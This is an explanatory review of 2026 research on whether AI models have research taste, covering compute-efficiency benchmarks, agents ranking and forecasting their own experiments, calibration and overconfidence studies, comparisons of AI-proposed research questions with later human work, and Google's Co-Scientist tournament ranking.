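In ordinary research, nobody supplies a reliable score after each experiment. Researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, and a poor one can make a weak approach look good. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher had no validation data and knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated.

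On these tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, keeping 49% of its efficiency. The older Opus 4.5's multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057, keeping 40%. With only four tasks, the intervals are wide, at 19% to 104% for Opus 5 and 13% to 110% for Opus 4.5. Both include 100%, which would mean no loss.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models because the experts had seen the scoring rule. Without it, they would presumably have slowed down too, so 0.54 is best read as a lower bound on how Opus 5 compares with people under the same conditions.

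Both models nearly always built their own test sets, but Opus 5 built better ones. It often used public datasets similar to what it expected in the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its results on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. A Researcher with an unrepresentative test set can reason correctly from every result and still follow the wrong line of inquiry. An assistant that pointed out the mismatch between the test set and the hidden data would be more useful than one that suggested another experiment.

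### Predicting the next score

A researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. To measure this skill, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments, some of them proposed by people, from 120 earlier runs on four tasks. For each one, they gave a model the task, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the run. The model had to predict the experiment's validation score.

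These predictions are closer to everyday research than predictions about published papers, because they include experiments that went badly. They still leave out experiments the Coder failed to complete, and they cover only experiments that somebody thought worth running.

To compare tasks with different scoring scales, Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If scores had been changing by 0.10 on average and a prediction was off by 0.04, the error counted as 0.4. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very inaccurate predictions could not dominate the average.

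Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. Even perfect knowledge of an experiment would leave some error, because results vary from run to run. To estimate this minimum, the team ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each with new seeds, which gave 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between the last-score rule and this minimum, which puts their error at about 0.41. They may be closer to the true minimum, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might carry out the same description.

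An error of 0.41 means a typical prediction misses by about two fifths of the usual change between experiments. Predictions this accurate could be enough to skip an experiment that looks certain to do badly, but not to choose between two that look similar. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' decision to have their model rank candidates instead of predicting scores.

The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The compute multiplier has grown much faster, so better prediction of scores probably explains only part of its recent growth. Jaffe and Sherburn's other results suggest that more persistent work and better combinations of known methods also contributed.

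### Is this research taste?

Jaffe and Sherburn call the part of taste they measure "experimental taste", because every Researcher is given its problem. If one Researcher needs half as much compute as another, they treat it as having twice as much experimental taste.

That step is debatable, because a Researcher can save compute without judging anything well. Suppose one Researcher remembers a standard recipe and reaches a good score in its first experiment, while another reaches the same score by testing several ideas and discarding the weak ones. The first gets the higher multiplier, even though the second has shown more of the skill needed when the standard recipe fails. Ren and colleagues' results suggest this difference is real, since the models they tested were much better at knowing which recipes usually work than at spotting exceptions.

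On the other hand, much of what people admire as taste in an experienced scientist is also knowledge of what has worked before. A laboratory that pays for computing benefits from the savings whether or not they come from such knowledge. The multiplier is also harder to inflate with plausible writing than a judge's grade, because it depends on whether the Researcher's ideas work.

The multiplier is too broad to measure how well models flag weak approaches, because it combines prior knowledge, the choice of experiments, the reading of results and the decision to stop. The behavioural findings separate some of these, and they are less favourable to the models than the multiplier is. Fable 5.1 did at least as well as the experts on the main estimate, but it was worse at checking whether results were due to luck and slower to stop. Kanke's study tests how well agents rank their own proposed experiments,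 which is closer to deciding which ideas to drop.

Jaffe and Sherburn list several other reasons for caution. Scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes and every task fits on a single processor, whereas leading laboratories run many experiments in parallel on far larger machines. Models may do worse when results are slower and less clear. But they could also do better than they did here, because the team put only limited effort into improving the models' scaffolds and spent about a thirtieth as much on each model's run as on an expert's.

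The growth in the multiplier has nevertheless influenced forecasts. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI capable of fully improving itself is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier estimate. His reasons include TasteVal and recent results in mathematics.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In some of that model's simulations, better research taste alone is enough to make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. Using their growth rate raised the share of such simulations from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, because it assumes the recent trend continues and applies equally to much larger experiments. It also assumes that skill at choosing problems improves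 as fast as skill at choosing experiments, and TasteVal has no data on that.

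## Ranking one's own experiments: rTaste

Jaffe and Sherburn assigned each Researcher a problem and scored what it achieved with the whole budget. In the same month, Kanke had agents choose their own questions and tested their judgement of each experiment separately. The agents read a new paper, proposed five small follow-up experiments, forecast the result of each, and ranked them by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate model then tried to carry out every experiment, whatever its rank.

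Some research agents test hypotheses in short pilots and run only the best-supported ones in full, so they never learn whether the experiments they rejected were good. Kanke ran every experiment and found that the one an agent ranked last passed its own test in 29% of cases, compared with 47% for the one it ranked first.

### From a paper to five results

The study used seven natural-language processing papers from August and September 2026, all with published code. It tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of four copies, in which two drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts, and a fourth chose the final five. One of the 84 attempts produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests. The other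 83 produced 415 experiments.

For each of its five experiments, the agent wrote a registration, a plan it could not change later. It contained a hypothesis, one statistic to measure, and a threshold the statistic had to pass. The agent then gave the probability that each experiment would pass and ranked the five.

In one case, the choice of threshold decided the result. Four attempts at one paper tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 points and failed. The models that later reviewed the evidence classified all four results as supporting the hypothesis.

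Either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the code for each experiment and ran it on one GPU, without seeing the forecast or the ranking. Kanke then deleted the results and reran the evaluation on a fresh machine, and got results for 412 of the 415 experiments.

Three auditor models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7) examined each result. An experiment counted as sound if most auditors agreed that the code followed the plan and the evidence was valid. It counted as valuable if their median rating was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. It counted as new if neither of two models that searched the literature found close earlier work.

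### Many good experiments, fewer surprising ones

By these standards, 194 of the 415 experiments, or 47%, were sound, valuable and new. The four larger models averaged about three such experiments in every five, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3.

Only 73 of the 194 were also non-obvious and went beyond the paper. An experiment counted as non-obvious if at least two of three reviewer models judged that no more than two of ten researchers in the area would list it after reading the paper. It went beyond the paper if it built on the work or opened a new direction instead of checking or explaining the paper's results. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of all the experiments that met both conditions. Experiments that met both conditions were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest.

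Many of the other ideas were predictable. Kanke had each model list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 44% of the agents' experiments matched something on these lists. One paper described a faster way to generate text and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. All eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of that argument. The check costs only a few dollars and is useful to anyone relying on the paper, but a researcher could easily think of it without an agent.

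Working as a team raised the average number of good experiments out of five by 0.71, but the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 1.52, so teamwork may have made no difference. The average cost of an attempt rose from about $15 to $24.

### Scoring the forecasts

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the experiment passed and 0 means it failed. For a forecast of 80%:

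- If the experiment passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all its forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Exaggeration does not pay under this rule. If the true chance of passing is *p* and the forecaster states *c*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

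The first part reflects uncertainty about the outcome, which the forecaster cannot change by stating a different number. The second part is a penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *c* equals *p*. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this property to train an agent to report its confidence honestly.

The agents in Kanke's study had an error score of 0.192. A forecaster that gave every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents' error was a fifth lower. The agents could therefore tell to some extent which experiments would pass.

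However, most of this skill did not depend on the agents' research. Kanke also asked a fresh copy of each model to make forecasts from the paper and the five registrations, without code, a literature search or the agent's reasoning. The agents scored only 0.006 better than the fresh copies, with an interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse.

The table lists the models by how often their experiments passed. The last column, calculated from those pass rates, gives the approximate score a model would get by stating its own pass rate every time, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

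| Experiments proposed by | Passed | Agent | Fresh copy | Stating the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.25 |
| All | 37% | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.23 |

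Astra's score looks much better than the others partly because its experiments usually failed, which made their outcomes easier to forecast. Luna would have scored better with a constant forecast of 29%.

The research may still have been useful, even though the difference between agents and fresh copies was small. A registration had to be detailed enough for another model to carry out the experiment, so it probably contained much of what the agent had learned. A laboratory may therefore be able to get a forecast of similar quality by giving a written plan to a model that had no part in the project. The average of six fresh models' forecasts scored 0.179, slightly better than the agents, and a fresh copy of Astra scored the same on its own.

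The four models whose experiments passed least often stated probabilities that were too high on average, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, whose experiments passed most often, stated probabilities that were too low. Two of the four, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, usually set a stricter test, in which the whole margin of error had to clear the threshold. The pattern may arise because models don't adjust their forecasts enough for how strict their own tests are, though six models are too few to be sure.

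Passing the threshold is also an imperfect measure of how informative an experiment was. The reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that failed, usually because it counted against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in a fifth of those that passed.

### The first idea on the list

To test the rankings, Kanke had the auditors rank each set of five by the value of the finished experiments. The agent's first choice matched the auditors' in 38% of attempts, compared with 20% for a random pick.

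That is not good evidence of judgement, because the experiment the agent had written first was the auditors' favourite about as often as the one it ranked first. The difference was 3 percentage points in favour of the top-ranked experiment, with an interval from −8 to 15, so ranking might improve the choice, make no difference, or make it slightly worse. The agents' top-ranked experiments were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

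The results were similar because the two choices were often the same experiment. Agents ranked their first-written experiment highest in 47% of attempts, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. The fresh copies acting as judges ranked the agent's first-written experiment highest in 39% of attempts on average.

Some of this order effect may be reasonable. A researcher asked for five ideas often starts with the best one, so ranking them in the order they were written would be correct. The auditors saw the experiments in random order and still preferred the first-written one more often than chance, which suggests that the agents tended to write better experiments first.

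The order effects in pairwise comparisons also occur in longer lists. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) found them in models that rank products or other items to recommend. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that most models choosing among 160 options strongly favoured those near the front, and that a similar preference remained when the numbering ran backwards. Kanke's agents ranked their experiments from a list in the order they had written them, so the study cannot show whether an early idea ranked highly because it was good or because it was near the top. Laboratories could cheaply help to distinguish the two by shuffling the list several times and asking for a new ranking each time.

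The rankings also favoured experiments that were likely to pass. Kanke had told the agents that a small experiment is useful only if its outcome isn't obvious in advance, yet their first choices passed much more often than their last. This preference is partly defensible, since the auditors also valued sound experiments more when they passed, mainly because the evidence was clearer. However, a cautious agent may rank its most original ideas near the bottom. The agents did not do this noticeably, as their first choices were both non-obvious and beyond the scope of the paper about as often as a random pick. The judges' first choices were both of these things less often than a random pick, so a researcher who asks a fresh model to choose from an agent's list may lose some of the more interesting ideas.

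### Models checking models

Language models made every judgement of quality in the study. Kanke tested the auditors by having another model insert a known fault into copies of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals. This result is encouraging, but all ten experiments came from one paper, and a deliberately inserted fault may be easier to find than an unintentional one.

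The auditors often disagreed. Kanke measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of auditors reached 0.56 to 0.69 on research value but only 0.09 to 0.32 on whether the code had followed the plan. The two models that checked for novelty reached 0.27. Opus 5.5 found close earlier work for 28 experiments and GPT-6.1 Sol for 117, so the total of 194 depends heavily on how strict GPT-6.1 Sol was.

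The auditors' preferences may also resemble the agents' for reasons unrelated to quality. Two of the three auditors were also proposers, and the auditors tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, as the judges did. Human researchers might have chosen different favourites, which could raise or lower the 38%. The auditors ranked the experiments after seeing the results, whereas the agents had to rank them beforehand. No human researchers did the same task, so it is unclear whether 38% is good by human standards.

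Kanke ran each attempt only once, so nobody knows how much the proposals or rankings would change if the same agent tried again. The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of its rank. They might reason more carefully if their rankings decided where the money went. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, letting them revise their plans after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

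### Confidence in one's own work

Not all of Kanke's agents were overconfident, but other experiments have found strong overconfidence when agents judge whether they can complete a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, one copy of the model wrote the solution and other copies estimated the chance of success. Some estimated before the work began, some reviewed the finished code, and others were told to look for bugs before estimating.

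| Model | Actual success | Estimate beforehand | Estimate from review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Even the best set of these estimates, which Opus 4.5 gave after looking for bugs, had a Brier score of 0.26, worse than the score of about 0.20 it would have received for stating its true success rate of 27% every time. The reviewers could read the code but not run tests, which made their job harder than an ordinary code review. Still, they could have expressed their uncertainty by giving lower estimates.

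Telling the three models to look for bugs lowered all their estimates but, like Ho and colleagues' strict prompt, did not always improve their judgement. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 points on failed solutions and 11 on successful ones. The other two models lowered theirs more on failed solutions than on successful ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) examined how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered older models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts.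 After a few failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more selective and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. If research agents behave the same way, correcting their probability estimates could improve their choices without changing how they weigh risks. The study had no human comparison either, and people are often overconfident too.

The evidence from research tasks is more mixed than that from programming tasks. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent running on the model GLM-4.7 designed algorithms for finding recurring patterns in DNA. Before each test, the agent predicted a range for the score. Across five versions of the agent, the score fell inside that range only 32% to 61% of the time. In four of the five versions, most scores outside the range were below it, and the predictions did not improve during a run. Making predictions did not by itself lead to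 better experiments, since an agent that made none did no worse.

Newer models did better in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), which asked them to predict how 269 changes would affect a program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 82% of the time whether the score would rise or fall. Accuracy may be lower in ordinary research, because the researchers had asked for about half of the changes to make the score worse, and such changes may be easier to recognise. Models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of other models.

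Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. This can coexist with the evidence of overconfidence because it comes from grouping changes by their actual results, and big successes usually include some luck that no forecaster could have expected. A researcher deciding what to run has only the prediction. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too optimistic for a researcher using them to choose experiments.

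An assistant that flags weak approaches also needs to notice trouble while the work is under way. Kaddour and colleagues had copies of each model read the partial work at three points. Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But it fell by 46 points on tasks the agent went on to solve and 38 points on those it failed, so falling confidence did not signal failure. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work after every step and found that Claude Sonnet models became more confident on average as they worked, which widened the gap between their estimates and their actual success.

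One reason for such results is that agents change their approach. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions that required long searches for information. They measured how often a successful attempt had a higher confidence score than a failed one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was about 60% halfway through and 85% at the end. On one set of questions, agents explicitly changed direction in 87% of attempts. An agent's low confidence halfway through may therefore have been correct about an approach it later abandoned, even though the attempt succeeded. To test whether an agent can flag a weak approach, an experimenter would have to score its confidence against the outcome of that approach rather than the final answer.

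Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success, but it may not teach this skill. Hathidara trained a small model to state its confidence at each step of a text-based game, using rewards based on the Brier score. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The trained model could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. An assistant with the same limitation could warn a researcher that a problem is hard without being able to say which approach to drop.

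## Choosing the question rather than the method

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a problem and tested how it would approach it. Someone still has to choose the problem, and that choice may matter more as AI makes the rest of research easier. In *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, a former associate editor of the international relations journal *Security Studies* recalls submissions doubling or tripling. Many were obviously bad, and the journal rejected 75% of submissions without sending them to reviewers. The editor expects competent papers to be harder to deal with, because once anyone can produce one on any topic, the difficult part will be identifying which questions are important.

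### Better designs, weaker questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested AI models' choice of question separately from their study design. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, covers only their own speciality, the study of American politics using the methods of economics. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a causal study with an important question and a design that could answer it. Each model made 15 attempts, which gave more than 260 usable proposals in total.

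The human standard was James Snyder, a leading political economist who had been one of Hall's advisers and often wrote papers with him. The models read summaries of 22 of his papers as examples of good taste. Graders then compared each model's proposals with condensed versions of his highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were PhD candidates in American politics, chosen because they did not know Snyder's work well. They answered two questions about each pair:

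- Which design would answer its own question more convincingly?
- If nobody yet knew the answers, which study would teach us more about something important in American politics?

The first question is whether one thing caused another or merely coincided with it. Suppose states with postal voting have higher turnout. Postal voting may have raised turnout, or those states may already have had more motivated voters. Early models tended to propose simple comparisons between states with and without a policy, which cannot distinguish these explanations. A natural experiment can do better because an outside event exposes some people to a change and not others, almost at random.

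Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, and later models remained weak for nearly two years. From January 2026, almost all the new models beat him on design, and they had started looking for natural experiments. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of its design comparisons, according to a summary of the results on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*).

The questions improved much less. 杨 reports that no model from before 2026 scored above 50% on them, and no OpenAI model has since. Astra 6.1 and 6.2 did worse than some less capable models. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder. That result could be luck, given 19 models with 15 attempts each, and the newer Fable 5.2 did not repeat it.

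The comparison probably overrates the models' research designs and underrates their questions. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods have improved since. He also had to find real data and carry out his studies, whereas a proposal can rely on a natural experiment that turns out not to exist. But his questions come from papers that became highly cited. A model's questions might be worse than his most of the time and still be better than those of an ordinary political scientist, whose proposals were not part of the comparison.

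Hall and Myers raise the more basic problem that the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. They wonder whether the quality of a question means much in a field like politics, or whether people value a question partly because a human asked it. The second explanation is unlikely in a blind comparison, unless the graders could guess the source. Disagreement alone doesn't explain the low scores either, since random votes would move every model's score towards 50%. Some graders, perhaps the AI ones, must have shared a preference for Snyder's questions. Baig and colleagues also found it hard to get agreement on research proposals in AI safety.

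### Comparing proposals with what a field did next

An experiment can compare proposed research questions with what researchers went on to study, which avoids asking graders what a good question is. Zhong and colleagues did this in IdeaTaste for four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models. They gave agents running on six language models the literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared groups of 300 proposals with the 1,136 to 5,188 papers published in each area between January and August 2026.

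One comparison measures the overlap between two documents' reference lists. If each cites 30 papers and they share 10, they cite 50 different papers in total, so the overlap is 10/50, or 20%. In the other comparison, a language model judges whether two documents share a type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, with rarer matches counting for more. Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another to get a human baseline. The agents reached about 26% of that baseline on references and 18% on ideas.

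These percentages make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. Someone finishing a paper in August 2026 could respond to everything published since January, but the literature available to the agents ended in 2025. There were also more human papers than proposals in each group, so the papers had more chances to match. The difference in numbers explains little, however, because the match improved only slowly when the team had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times more than before.

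Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents find the directions a field pursues much more easily than its concrete approaches. To examine directions, they labelled the task and method in each document. The table shows how many different labels appeared in automated research, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as there were human papers.

| Source | Tasks | Methods | Combinations of the two |
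|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents choosing freely | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents given a map of the field | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents given a topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents given a topic and one another's proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

The agents in the last row covered most of what the human researchers worked on, but only about half of the human combinations when weighted by how common each was. However, the experimenters had assigned these agents' topics, roughly in proportion to how common each topic was in the earlier literature. Agents that chose their own topics covered 36 tasks instead of 200, and telling them how crowded each direction was made almost no difference. The coverage in the last row is therefore good evidence that agents can take up a direction they are given, but not that they can find one themselves.

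The evidence about approaches is also less clear than the conclusion suggests. The next table shows the share of 2026 papers on automated research that had a match for each part of the idea. The agents again worked on assigned topics, this time with 300 proposals per model.

| Part of the idea | Matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
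| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Human papers seldom share an approach with one another, so a low figure is normal. DeepSeek reached 18% of the human level on problems but only 10% on approaches and 3% on plans, which supports the conclusion. Llama did better on approaches (35%) than on problems (28%), which does not support it. Both models were far behind humans on problems, so the choice of question is still a large part of the gap.

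A different approach isn't necessarily worse. One 2026 paper dealt with models that keep specialised parts outside fast memory and lose time fetching them. The researchers retrained the component that selects the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. One proposal from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B was instead to predict which parts the model would need and fetch them early. This counts as a failure to match the paper, though it might work well. This is one reason models can do well on design in SnyderBench and badly on approaches in IdeaTaste. Hall and Myers's graders could reward any convincing design, whereas a match requires the approach the researchers happened to choose.

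### Crowding into the same ideas

The agents that chose freely concentrated on a few tasks, and a much larger study found a similar tendency across science. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. Each idea started from five related papers. GPT-5.4 and four smaller open models generated the ideas, using a plain prompt and four agent frameworks, and all the instructions asked for novelty.

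The researchers represented each idea as a list of numbers, so that ideas with similar meanings lay close together. Ideas from agents in the same area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers, which makes the agents' ideas 7.5% less spread out. Using several models would help only a little, since ideas from different models were still 0.570 apart. A field could lose a lot if thousands of researchers followed the same suggestions, even if the suggestions were sound and may not hurt any researcher individually.

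The agents' ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (average distance 0.322) than were later human papers that cited at least one of the five (0.410). This comparison favours the humans, because a paper may cite one of the five in passing and be about something else, whereas the agents had to start from all five.

Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each idea's research question from its methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. This fits the SnyderBench results and Kanke's finding that only 73 of 415 proposed experiments were good, were non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. But most human papers probably keep an existing question too, so the 10.5% is hard to interpret without the same figure for human papers. New questions were also much more common in sociology and business than in engineering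 and the natural sciences.

### Why later popularity is a poor measure

A good question can remain unpopular because nobody yet has the means to answer it. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language. There is no established dataset or agreed measure of success, so the researcher might spend the first year creating them. A rival who already has data and early results proposes to study an English-language system. A funding panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible. If panels keep deciding this way, the small language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before, and a model trained to predict what researchers will study would learn to pass over it too.

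Agents can also give too much weight to whether a question is ready to study. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) set 500 tasks about the future of AI research, such as ranking several directions for a team, and scored the answers against later papers. In one task, an agent ranked the evaluation of embodied AI, which includes robots, last because the tools were immature. The reference answer made it the top priority. The agent's answer scored 0.892 out of 1 for support in the earlier literature but 0.200 for agreement with what happened later.

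That case was extreme, but good sourcing was generally a poor predictor of foresight. Averaged over four language models, agents scored 0.64 for agreement with later developments, compared with 0.62 for the same models answering without literature. The difference in persuasiveness, as scored by a statistical model trained on human ratings, was larger, at 0.65 for the agents and 0.60 for the models without literature. A researcher who asks an agent what to work on may therefore get a more convincing answer that isn't much better. Having the agents check the step from evidence to decision, for example by separating causes from symptoms, improved agreement with later developments by only 0.028.

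Citations measure a paper's popularity, but they have similar faults. *TastyBench* ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gathered citations over their first 15 months, then had models compare summaries of them in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told that citations were the only goal. These models are now old, and nobody tested whether people could do better. All the papers used reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason, so the test measures which method became popular more than which question deserved work.

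The team also cautions that citation rates may reflect the authors' fame or how much computing they had, and that this test, like others built on published papers, leaves out ideas that failed. Tang and Yang also used citations, estimating an idea's likely impact from those of the 20 human papers closest to it in meaning. The agents' ideas scored 0.387 and later human papers 0.492. But when Tang and Yang applied the method to human papers, its estimates correlated at only 0.155 with the papers' own citation scores, so it is of very little use for judging a single idea.

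Despite these faults, a developer can train a model on citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) first collects pairs of papers and labels which one has more citations relative to comparable work. It then trains a model called Scientific Judge to predict that label from titles and abstracts. Finally, it uses the judge's predictions as the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Abstracts usually mention results, so the judge may learn to recognise a successful paper more than a promising question. Scientific Thinker is rewarded for ideas that resemble much-cited work, which could worsen the crowding that Tang and Yang found.

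### Original questions that nobody took up

Scoring a model against what humans did next also seems unfair to original thinkers, since an excellent question that no researcher pursued earns no credit.

Zhong and colleagues anticipated this objection. They had eleven reviewers score 96 proposals, half of which matched a human paper, and 96 of the 2026 papers, without knowing the source of each. On a scale from 0 to 100 for chance of success, the unmatched proposals scored 46.6 and the matched ones 54.2. Human papers that no proposal matched scored 72.4, so the reviewers did not mark papers down for being unusual. The team concludes that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities.

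The scores support only part of that conclusion. Reviewers rated the contribution of unmatched and matched proposals almost equally, at 45.1 and 45.5. They evidently thought the unmatched ideas were less likely to work, but about as worthwhile if they did. They also marked proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, compared with 39% for papers, so suspicion of AI may have lowered the proposals' scores. Finally, reviewers were forecasting success, and Si and colleagues found that forecasts of this kind were weakly related to how projects turned out.

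The differences between models are a bigger problem for using matches with human ideas to measure taste. A laboratory that chose its assistant by how many human ideas it matched would have picked Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals reviewers scored lowest for contribution, at 17.7. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest and scored 63.5, higher than the human papers' 54.0. Each model had only 16 proposals in the review, but the difference is large.

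Pursuing some of the questions that agents proposed and nobody took up would directly test whether they were original or just bad. Few researchers would spend years on them without support, and the usual grant competition favours projects that already have data. Trattner and LaRosa argue that funders need a way to support worthwhile questions that cannot yet produce a competitive application. A funder that did this could include a few of the agents' questions.

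## Selecting hypotheses for the laboratory: Co-Scientist

A biology laboratory can test only a few of its ideas, because an experiment may occupy people and equipment for weeks while cells grow. Google built Co-Scientist, a system of language-model agents, to propose hypotheses and help researchers choose among them. A researcher describes a goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a disease, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses. Google announced the system in February 2025, and its developers published a paper about it in *Nature* in May 2026.

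### How Co-Scientist ranks ideas

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes six specialised agents and a supervisor that coordinates them, all based on Gemini models. The Generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and the Proximity agent groups similar ones to keep the search broad. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. The Ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs and staging simulated debates about them. The Evolution agent refines and combines the leading ideas, and the Meta-review agent draws on the debates to write the final proposal.

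The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, a type of score developed for chess players. A hypothesis gains points by winning a comparison, and it gains more by beating a higher-rated opponent. In the standard formula, a hypothesis with rating R_A that meets one with rating R_B has this expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Its new rating is R_A + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Co-Scientist's settings. Suppose hypothesis A has a rating of 1,300, hypothesis B has 1,200, and K is 32, a common value in chess. A's expected score is then 0.64.

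- If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points, so the ratings become 1,311.5 and 1,188.5.
- If B wins, A loses 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points, so the ratings become 1,279.5 and 1,220.5.

Comparing every pair among 100 hypotheses would take 4,950 comparisons, while ratings can give a rough order after far fewer. But like other pairwise tests, the tournament only ranks hypotheses against each other, so one finishes first even if none is worth pursuing.

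A language model also picks the winner of each comparison, so a high rating means that the model preferred the idea. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, acknowledge that the rating is "not based on an independent ground truth". They checked it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, and found that answers with higher ratings were more often correct. This is encouraging, but a model may be much better at recognising correct answers to settled questions than at judging untested ideas.

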